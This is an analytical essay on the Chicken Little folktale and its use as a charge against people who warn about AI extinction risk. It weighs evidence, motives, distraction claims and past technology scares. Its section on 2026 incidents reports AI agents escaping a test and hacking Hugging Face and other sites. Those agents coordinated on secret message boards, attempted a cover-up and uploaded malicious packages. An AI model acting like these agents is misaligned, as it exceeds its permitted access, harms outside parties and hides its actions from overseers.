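# Chicken Little and the charge that AI doomers say the sky is falling

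## The folktale and how its name became an accusation

"Chicken Little" is the usual American name for a European folktale about a young hen who mistakes a small falling object for the sky collapsing. She runs to raise the alarm, other farmyard animals join her, and in the best-known versions a fox eats them all. British readers more often know the story as "Henny Penny" or "Chicken Licken". Its catchphrase, "The sky is falling!", is now an English idiom for a hysterical or mistaken belief that disaster is near, and Americans call a person who spreads such a belief a Chicken Little. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), critics use the name for people who warn that the technology could end in catastrophe.

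Critics also call these people AI doomers. A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The label is usually hostile, though a few people accept it. Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Doomers fear that developers will build such a system before they know how to give it the goals they intend, and that people then won't be able to correct it or switch it off. They call this an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, while others put the chance closer to one in ten and think that is enough to act on.

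### The barnyard story

People told the tale aloud before anyone printed it. Folklorists classify it as type 20C in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, the standard catalogue of folktale plots. In *The End of the World*, Ashliman (1999) collects more than a dozen versions and related tales, from India to Norway, and describes them as stories that "make light of paranoia and mass hysteria".

The English text that James Orchard Halliwell published in 1849 has the plot most readers would recognise. Chicken-Licken goes to the wood, and an acorn drops on her "poor bald pate". She concludes that the sky has fallen and turns back to tell the king. On the road she meets Hen-Len, who is going to the wood for food but turns back with her on hearing the news. Cock-Lock, Duck-Luck, Drake-Lake, Goose-Loose, Gander-Lander and Turkey-Lurkey do the same in turn. The report passes through seven birds before it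 reaches Turkey-Lurkey, and the acorn is still the only evidence for it. Then Fox-Lox offers to show them the way to the king but takes them to his hole, where he and his young eat them.

Just Mathias Thiele had printed a Danish version in 1823, which Benjamin Thorpe later translated into English. When a nut knocks the chicken Kluk off his feet, he announces that all the world is falling. The animals run away instead of going to tell a king, and the fox runs with them. In the wood, the fox counts the group, starting with himself, and snaps up whoever comes last, then counts again until nobody else is left. In Robert Chambers's Scots version of 1842, a pea falls on a hen at a stack of pea-straw, and she sets out to tell the king, as Chicken-Licken does.

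The American name goes back at least to John Greene Chandler, an illustrator and wood engraver who published *The Remarkable Story of Chicken Little* in Roxbury, Massachusetts, in 1840. According to the American Antiquarian Society, the booklet was for sale at a fair to raise money for the Bunker Hill Monument, and copies are extremely rare. In *Where are the PC police?*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2016) transcribed the few pages that were online. They match the text of a later Boston reprint, Degen, Estes & Co.'s *Chicken Little*, which has the complete story. In this version, a leaf from a rose-bush falls on Chicken Little's tail while she is in a gentleman's garden "where she had no business to be".

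Chandler's animals are less gullible than Halliwell's. Each asks "how do you know it?", and the later ones trace the report back through each teller to Chicken Little, who says that she heard it and saw it and that "part of it fell on my tail". She is a sincere first-hand witness, so more questions would only have produced more testimony, and none of the animals goes back to the rose-bush to check. Fox Lox asks the same questions, gets the same answers, and tells them all to hurry into his den. The booklet ends by blaming the deaths on "the foolish fright of Chicken Little", which is harsh, since the fright alone would only have made the animals run.

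### The lion who went to look

A much older relative of the tale is the Daddabha Jataka, number 322 of the Jatakas, Buddhist stories about the Buddha's earlier lives. It may be some 25 centuries old. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' English version, *The Birth Story about the Pounding Sound*, monks ask the Buddha whether there is any virtue in the ascetics they have seen lying on thorns and enduring fire. He replies that there is none, and that such practices are like the noise the hare heard. The monks do not know about the hare, so he tells them the story. Even in this version, the Buddha uses the story to discredit people by comparison, though the ascetics had not warned anyone of anything.

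The hare is lying under a young palm, wondering what would happen to him if the earth were destroyed, when a ripe fruit falls on a palm leaf. He takes the thud for the earth's destruction and flees without looking back. A hundred thousand hares follow him, then deer, boars, buffaloes, rhinoceroses, tigers and elephants, until the column is a league long and heading for the sea. A young lion, the future Buddha, learns why they are running and concludes at once that the earth is not ending. He gets in front of them, roars three times, and asks who saw it happen. The elephants refer him to the lions, the lions to the tigers, and so on until he reaches the hare who ran first.

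The lion has already guessed that a falling fruit caused the panic, but he goes to look anyway. He tells the herd to wait, carries the hare back to the grove, finds the fruit on the leaf, and checks that the ground is whole before returning to tell the animals not to be afraid. The closing verses are a reproach to the beasts because they "hastened not to view the scene". In a Tibetan version in Ashliman's collection, an entire tree crashes into a lake, and a deity draws the moral: "Let not men believe in words. They ought to see everything for themselves."

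| Version | What falls | What the frightened animal does | Who goes to look | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daddabha Jataka | A ripe fruit, onto a palm leaf | Flees; others ask why and follow | The lion, taking the hare with him | The stampede stops and all survive |
| Thiele, 1823 | A nut, onto a chicken's back | Tells the others to run | Nobody | The fox eats them one by one in the wood |
| Chandler, 1840 | A rose leaf, onto a chicken's tail | Runs away in fright | Nobody, though all ask how she knows | The fox kills them in his den |
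| Chambers, 1842 | A pea, onto a hen's head | Sets out to tell the king | Nobody | The fox and his young eat them |
| Halliwell, 1849 | An acorn, onto a chicken's head | Sets out to tell the king | Nobody | The fox and his young eat them |

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the story against a warning. A reader of the European versions learns that alarm makes people easy prey, and could conclude that it is sensible to ignore the hen. The Jataka doesn't support that conclusion, because the lion is sure from the start that the hare is wrong but still goes to the palm grove to check. Nancy Jecker and co-authors later brought this older version into the argument about AI.

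### Other endings

In some versions, the fox doesn't catch all the birds. Joseph Jacobs printed the tale as he had heard it in Australia in 1860. In his version, the fox needs two bites to kill the cock, who has time to call out, and Henny-Penny runs home without ever telling the king. The warner has something to gain in a Scottish variant in Ashliman's collection, where Chickie Birdie hopes from the outset that the king will reward him. He and his friends trick the fox into a boiler and scald him. The king, who does not check the claim either, thanks them and orders them a good dinner.

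The Norwegian version reverses the usual roles by making the fox the doubter. A hen dreams that the world will end unless she gets to Dovrefjell, a mountain region, and a cock, a duck and a goose join her. "Stuff and nonsense," the fox tells them, and invites them to his warm den, where he roasts the goose and the duck. The hen and the cock escape up the chimney. The storyteller jokes that the world would surely have ended if they had not reached Dovrefjell, though the only evidence for this is that the world still exists.

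Walt Disney's studio filmed the tale twice and changed the cause of the panic both times. In the nine-minute cartoon of 1943, part of a wartime series requested by the US government, Foxy Loxy cannot get past the farm's fence and its armed farmer. Following the advice in a psychology manual to start with the least intelligent, he drops a piece of wood painted sky-blue on Chicken Little. The first attempt fails because the cock who leads the flock examines the "piece of the sky" and sees that it is wood. The fox then spreads rumours against the cock, flatters Chicken Little into claiming the leadership, and knocks the cock out with a second board. The birds run to a cave, where he eats them all. Inspecting the evidence is enough to stop the panic in the Jataka, but it does not save this flock, because the fox can fake the evidence and ruin the inspector's reputation. Accounts differ on whether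 the manual was originally *Mein Kampf*. According to *Chicken Little (film)*, an entry from Disney's own fan club, D23, the studio had planned to show the fox with Hitler's book but made the film generic so that it would last. The Disney historian David Gerstein holds that the book was on screen in 1943 and that the studio replaced it for a postwar reissue.

In the 2005 feature film, something really does fall from the sky and hit Chicken Little. His father assumes it was an acorn, and the townspeople accept this without finding one and laugh at Chicken Little for a year. The object turns out to be a camouflage panel from an invisible alien spacecraft. Chicken Little is also right when he warns that aliens have come, although their apparent invasion turns out to be two parents looking for their lost child.

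### From story to insult

The name entered politics within four years of the Roxbury booklet. Peleg W. Chandler mocked election-eve harangues in *The Morals of Freedom*, his oration before Boston's city authorities on 4 July 1844. He remarked that anyone who listened to them might think "the fable of Chicken Little" was coming true. He evidently expected his audience to know the story. He also stretched it a little, since election speakers may gain from the fear they stir up and the hen in the 1840 booklet gains nothing.

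Merriam-Webster's *Chicken Little* entry dates the noun to 1895 and defines it as "one who warns of or predicts calamity especially without justification". The two dates do not conflict, because the orator referred to the fable, whereas the dictionary records the name used by itself for a kind of person. The word "especially" means that the name can also apply to someone whose warning is justified, and the dictionary's own example is a climatologist whom some people called Chicken Little although "the climatologist had the data". Speakers can therefore apply the name before anyone has established whether the warning is sound, so its use is not evidence either way.

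Merriam-Webster's newspaper examples show how varied the targets are. In the *Miami Herald* in May 2025, some people in the real estate industry, who had a stake in the warning being wrong, said experts who feared a plunge in property values like that of 2008 were like Chicken Little. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2024 that critics had thought of the health campaigner Dr. Wolfe as a "regulatory Chicken Little" after early campaigns against Alka-Seltzer, cough syrup, contact lenses, toothpaste and all of dentistry. Their complaint was that he raised too many alarms. The name has also been used for followers, as when a religious paper of 1922 dismissed people who encouraged quack medicine as "Goosey Pooseys and Chicken Lickens". Since the 1950s, some writers have used "Chicken Little syndrome" for the despair or passivity that a frightening message can produce in its audience, although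 everybody in the story runs.

The retort "Chicken Little was right" is nearly as familiar as the insult. Jonathan Lighter, one of O'Toole's correspondents, bought a novelty button with those words on it in New York in 1968, and the Californian band The Turtles released a song of that title at about the same time.

### The boy who cried wolf

People who want to dismiss a warning often cite one of Aesop's fables instead of Chicken Little, and many treat the two stories as the same. In the Library of Congress' *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a boy is bored with minding his master's sheep. His master has told him to call for help if a wolf attacks. He has seen no sign of one, but he runs towards the village shouting "Wolf! Wolf!", and the villagers who come to help find him laughing. A few days later he does it again. Then one evening a wolf does attack. The boy shouts as before, but the villagers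 refuse to be fooled again, and the wolf kills many of the sheep. The moral is that people do not believe liars even when they tell the truth.

Chicken Little sincerely but mistakenly infers from a falling acorn that the sky is falling, whereas the boy who cried wolf lies, knowing that the pasture is safe. The villagers check the boy's first two alarms and suffer only when they ignore the third. The barnyard animals never check the hen's alarm, and they die because they act on it. Their killer is a fox that nobody had thought to fear, while the danger in the boy's story is the wolf he had lied about.

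Critics who call AI doomers Chicken Littles grant that they are sincere but attack their judgement. A critic who thinks they spread fear for money or influence is comparing them to the fox instead, and needs evidence about their motives, not just evidence of a mistake like Chicken Little's about the acorn. Saying that they cry wolf accuses them of dishonesty or at least, in the looser everyday sense of the phrase, of repeatedly raising alarms that came to nothing. That comparison is awkward for a critic who wants to reassure people, because a wolf does come at the end of Aesop's fable.

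## The charge that AI warnings are weakly founded, self-interested and distracting

Critics who use the tale against AI warnings mean different things by it. In Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* (June 2021), Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, attacks an article by the futurist George Dvorsky on how a superintelligence might destroy humanity. Marks calls it one of the most irresponsible pieces about AI of the previous five years and compares its thesis to the claim that the earth is flat. He thinks Dvorsky has misunderstood what a computer is, much as the hen misunderstood the acorn.

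*AI and the falling sky*, by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four co-authors (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), opens with the hare of the Jataka, whose false alarm starts a stampede. The paper calls Chicken Little the American retelling and uses the story to caution against "calamity thinking" about AI. It returns at the end to the lion, who stops the animals by telling them not to be afraid, but it leaves out his walk back to the palm grove to check, which is what justified his reassurance.

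The third case concerns jobs. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay comparing the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic. He wrote that AI could already do much of his own job and that his readers' jobs were next. The essay had 42 million views on X when the technology site Mashable responded with *The AI industry has a big Chicken Little problem* (2026), which the blog Creative Collaboration reposted. The article complains that people in the industry have repeatedly issued such warnings, and that a warning from an AI entrepreneur is "a sales pitch". It thus attributes to Chicken Little the repeated alarms of the boy who cried wolf and the self-interest of the fox.

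Mashable argued against Shumer that AI still made things up. A lawyer had counted 912 cases of invented material in legal work, and OpenAI put the error rate of its latest model at 10.9 percent. But the same article says that AI has "decimated" the job market for entry-level coders, which is much of what Shumer was warning about. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) also agreed that AI now does complex work at record speed, but still called Shumer's essay irresponsible. Shumer replied that even a 20 percent chance would entitle people to time to prepare, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. Doomers make the same argument about extinction, and its strength depends on how well founded the probability is.

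### How good the evidence is

Marks thinks the chance is nil, because AI "is and will remain a tool". He grants that it can do harm in bad hands or through an oversight, but never through any intent of its own. He cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no algorithm can reproduce human mathematical insight. He also cites the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating the symbols and produces replies that a native speaker would accept. Searle concludes that running a program is not the same as understanding. Marks adds the Lovelace test, which requires a computer to show real creativity, and says no computer has passed it or ever will.

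Searle's argument does not help Marks much here, because the room gives good replies without understanding them. A machine could likewise understand nothing and still beat people at planning or at breaking into computers. Doomers fear a system that is very good at reaching goals nobody intended, whether or not it understands anything. Penrose's argument would set a limit on what machines can do, but five years of progress have made such a limit harder to defend. Marks also writes that developers should make a potentially harmful AI system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Most doomers would welcome a requirement that AI companies meet that standard before building a superintelligence. Marks can hold this view without being a doomer only because he is certain that nobody will ever build one.

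Jecker and colleagues object more carefully that forecasts of AI extinction, unlike those of other serious risks, "cannot draw on empirical evidence". They quote Yudkowsky, who says that AI has no actuarial statistics like those that let people assign a small annual probability to an asteroid strike. In the same quotation, he adds that nobody has a precise model that could rule out an AI catastrophe either. If so, the lack of data counts against confident reassurance as well as confident doom. It also counts against the paper's own assumption that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes are each at least as likely as AI to become existential risks.

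The remaining support for the warnings is the judgement of people who know the technology. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A higher estimate reached a far larger audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade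 at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that both men were sincere. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI hype, but he defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or a Democratic operative. He objects that even if machines become superintelligent (which he expects eventually), want to take over (which he doesn't expect soon) and can't be unplugged, somebody still has to explain how they would kill every human. He says he has never seen a doomer do this well. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he finds it weak on this point.

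Doomers usually reply that nobody can predict the winning moves of a much stronger chess player, though anyone can predict who will win. That is a fair answer to a demand for details, but it does less to explain why humanity's defeat would leave no survivors, which is the outcome Hubinger's estimate covers. In his headline, however, Marcus denies only that AI will kill everyone by 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

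The science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects that Hubinger's estimate seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work", in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. AI has caused no past extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so the estimate can only be a degree of belief, like a doctor's guess about a disease with no previous cases. Such a guess can be reasonable, but outsiders can't check it without the reasoning behind it, and Ball is right that interviewers rarely asked for it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball reports that when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter just said "Wow".

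The size of the audience also added no evidence for the warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that this was an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. The birds on the road to the king in Chicken Little were in the same kind of cascade. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

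### The incidents of 2026

When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic reported that its own agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta reported one such case. In late August independent investigators published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents had taken part, coordinating the break-in and an attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had set up.

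Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. She felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. More cases came to light in September, according to Futrelle. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki, and later that they had hit RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Security researchers also reported attacks on more than two dozen sites that OpenAI had not acknowledged.

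Defenders of the warnings have mostly answered the charge of baseless panic without mentioning Chicken Little, but Futrelle offers an alternative to her acorn. He calls 2026 a "cockroach summer", because one cockroach in the kitchen usually means an infestation. Seeing a cockroach is evidence of an infestation because clean kitchens have so few of them, whereas acorns fall just as often when the sky is sound. So the incidents support the doomers to the extent that they would have been less likely if advanced AI were easy to control.

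But there is a more mundane explanation for the break-in. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Its staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, bad security caused the break-in, and would have done so whether or not a superintelligence could be controlled. Doomers can answer that careless companies are part of the danger they warn about, and that a more capable system would leave staff less time to notice a problem.

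Both readings fit the facts, which limits what the incidents can prove. They are direct evidence that current agents will break rules to finish a task, work together and hide what they have done, and that this can go unnoticed for a while. Before this summer, a critic could call those fears speculative. But no agent in these cases tried to kill anyone or survived a determined effort to shut it down. Cotra's "halfway" also assumes that the second half is no harder than the first. The investigators did at least go and check, like the lion and unlike anyone in Halliwell's story.

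### What the messengers gain

Marks and Marcus think the warners are mistaken, but others suspect the warners of promoting AI. The usual word for this is criti-hype, criticism or alarm that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. Jones says that they offered no evidence, that journalists repeated their round numbers, and that AI companies got publicity they could hardly have bought. Jones also says there is no evidence at all of recursive self-improvement, the scenario behind Hubinger's estimate, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. That goes too far, because even the Mashable article had reported seven months earlier that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself. However, a model that speeds up its developers' work is still some way from a runaway loop.

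In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) apply the sociological idea of a moral panic to AI. In an ordinary moral panic, newspapers and politicians raise the alarm about a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the leading alarmists about AI are the chief executives, scientists and investors of the companies that make it, who are also asking for capital and subsidised energy. When these people say that the technology could destroy civilisation, they vouch for its power, and so for its market value.

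Jecker and colleagues' argument does not require anyone to have such a plan. By the definition they use, a conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one, and the person may be unaware of it. AI companies profit from AI, so Jecker and colleagues do not want them leading the ethical debate. In the University of Washington's press release for the paper, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker adds that tech leaders have no training in ethics. She also praises, as a good direction for AI discourse, a university partnership in which Amazon and Nvidia are investing. Few readers would conclude from this that her paper is wrong, and they should not conclude that Hubinger is wrong because of his interests either.

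The charge of criti-hype fits some people who warn about AI better than others. It fits a chief executive who talks of doom while raising money. It fits Hinton poorly, since he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and it fits Leike and Coxon no better. It does not fit people who never had an AI product to sell, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared the same year. Outsiders can have interests too. Marcus reckons that doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, and frightening books sell. But those interests would lead them to exaggerate the danger, not to help OpenAI find customers.

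Coxon wrote in his post that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. This claim could help to settle whether the fears are marketing, because if they were, people should express them more strongly in public. It is only one person's testimony, but journalists could test it by asking other people who have left.

Proving that people who warn about AI have a selfish motive would not settle whether their warnings are true. *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* (Sumner, 2026) says that AI leaders may be "lying liars" and their products could still cause a worldwide disaster. Self-interest matters most when a person's word is the only evidence. It is therefore a good reason to discount Hubinger's 10 percent, but not the Hugging Face attack, which investigators could study from tens of thousands of the agents' own messages.

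Two related complaints could hold even if the warnings are true. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues that the more immediate danger is letting AI companies decide how they are governed. Someone who expects extinction has every reason to agree with him. Marcus says a decade of doomer talk has made the leading companies richer, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says AI will kill us all. He may be right, although investors had other reasons to invest in AI in those years. If he is, doomers should change their tactics, but AI would be just as dangerous.

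### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI causes now. Jecker and colleagues list biased algorithms, false information, loss of privacy and the displacement of artists among those harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the same argument, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly wrote a reply objecting to the wish to push the subject aside. For some time, neither side had much data on whether the distraction was real.

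Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

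The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a result below 0.05 as statistically significant.

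| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
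| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was in the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about editors and legislators, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a front page or a parliamentary session has limited room. The participants, recruited online, also saw a handful of headlines only once, which is much less exposure than readers had in September 2026. But the critics have not shown that regulators dropped any particular measure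 because of extinction talk. Jecker's paper itself cites a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists in which most were worried about near-term problems with AI in research, such as fraud and entrenched bias, which suggests they had not been very distracted.

The experiments did not test for the kind of distraction Ball has in mind. News reports described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue", as if they were a criminal or a virus, when the company had chosen to run the test and failed to secure it. Such language can draw attention away from the people responsible. But doomers don't have to talk that way, and Coxon's complaint was against two named companies.

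Jecker's paper is also milder than its title and press release suggest. Jecker and colleagues call for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, including AI's possible benefits in medicine. The extinction statement that AI company leaders signed in 2023, which the paper quotes as an example of alarm, likewise calls for making the risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The two sides disagree about how much weight each concern should get, but neither asks anyone to ignore the other's concerns.

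The exchange that followed in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* was largely about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. The commentary *A Sleight of Hand* (2024) sided with Jecker. It argued that longtermists weigh an unlimited number of future people against those alive today, so that abstract and uncertain benefits outweigh concrete harms, and that this often suits the longtermists themselves. In the same issue, *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) called for a bioethics that spans generations. Jecker and her co-authors returned to present-day injustice in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024).

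The objection to longtermism has force against anyone who would neglect today's poor for the sake of people in the distant future, but little against Hubinger, whose estimate covers the next ten years. Nearly everyone who would die in that scenario is already alive, including the people biased algorithms now reject for jobs and loans.

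## The comparison with past technology scares

Some critics accept that doomers are sincere but still distrust them. They reason by induction that because so many earlier technologies did not cause the disasters people feared, the fear of AI is probably mistaken too. They see AI doom as the latest technopanic, a widespread public fear of a new technology out of proportion to its danger.

*The Chicken Littles of Silicon Valley*, a February 2026 essay in Security Boulevard, concludes, "The sky isn't falling. It never does." Most of its evidence is about work. Printing ruined the scribes and cars ruined the farriers and stable hands, but both created far more jobs than they destroyed. The economist David Autor found that about 60 percent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. This is some reason to doubt forecasts of permanent mass unemployment. But the scribes feared for their trade,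 so their case is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction. The essay credits human adaptability for the past recoveries. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy had argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) that such confidence in adaptation is misplaced, because AI advances too fast for safety standards to keep up.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places AI in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include the *New Republic*'s announcement of an age of famine in 1964 and claims in the early 1970s that the earth could not support 4 billion people, half its present population. He also includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and counts this as a failure because COVID-19 killed 7 million people in three years. This is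 an odd example of a false alarm, because a pandemic did follow and the 7 million figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

Mueller (2026), a political scientist responding to Hubinger's 10 percent estimate, gives more relevant examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He recalls that after the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H.G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected even worse wars to come. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that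 nothing could prevent.

### Six earlier scares

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a *New York Times* conference in 2024 that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Nobody seems to have said that either would end the world. Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that rail travel was causing hidden madness, and some railway by-laws required insane passengers to travel in separate carriages. Overhead electric wires were a real danger, and New Yorkers sensibly demanded that companies bury them in 1889 after a lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires in public view.

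| Scare | What people feared | Was extinction claimed? | Expert opinion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 19th century | Speed and jolting would drive passengers mad | No | Some doctors agreed | No wave of madness |
| Electricity, 1880s and 1890s | Deadly shocks, especially from alternating current | No | Engineers knew the danger; Thomas Edison played it up against a rival | Some deaths, then safer wiring |
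| Overpopulation, from 1968 | Famines killing hundreds of millions | Rarely | Divided | Population more than doubled without them |
| Nuclear power, from the 1970s | Reactor accidents, radiation and waste | No | Less worried than the public | A few serious accidents |
| Y2K, 1990s | Computer failures spreading through banks and power grids | Rarely, though some expected society to collapse | Agreed on the fault, not on its scale | Minor failures |
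| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | A black hole swallowing the Earth | Yes | Physicists rejected it | The collider has run without harm |

Defenders of the AI warnings who reviewed these scares found that people either feared something much smaller than extinction or feared extinction against expert advice. For example, a man in Hawaii with a minor in physics sued to stop the collider, and CERN, which built it, published physicists' reasons for thinking it safe. Experts have occasionally raised such a fear themselves. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts. AI is different because many of the field's leading researchers share the fear and nobody has a calculation like Bethe's.

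Nuclear weapons don't fit the pattern. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said in 1963 that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century. Russell put the odds at "about three to one against survival". Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, cites Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Miron answers that they have not. The committee was describing what would happen if war broke out, so the peace since then does not refute its warning. Still, eminent people who understood the technology did predict an end of civilisation that has not happened.

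The induction also requires those fears to have been mistaken, and few people think they were. Even Lewis grants that nuclear war "alone posed real existential threat". The prime minister was wrong about the end of European civilisation, but the next war did kill tens of millions of Europeans. Mueller himself quotes with approval a newspaper editorial's claim that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If people survived the bomb because of restraint, the warnings may have helped to produce it, and doomers are asking for restraint too.

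Overpopulation is a better case for the sceptics. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968. "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come," Ehrlich said. Farm output grew faster than population, partly because plant breeders were working to prevent the famines he predicted. The scare itself did harm, and Pessimists Archive blames it for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. The article also quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a prophet admits that the reason he gave was wrong. Yudkowsky, who has refused to give dates, has no good answer to this, though he could still be right about what is coming without knowing when.

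People disagree about whether the fear of nuclear power was a false alarm. Critics say that panic after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 stopped the building of American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, argue that the decline began before the accident. Utilities ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, as borrowing costs rose and demand for electricity weakened. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima later showed that large releases of radiation were possible. But coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so too much fear of reactors can also lead to deaths.

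### Y2K and the prevention paradox

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that this would stop individual machines and that the failures would spread through power, telephone and banking networks. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. When 2000 began, the worst problem reported in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

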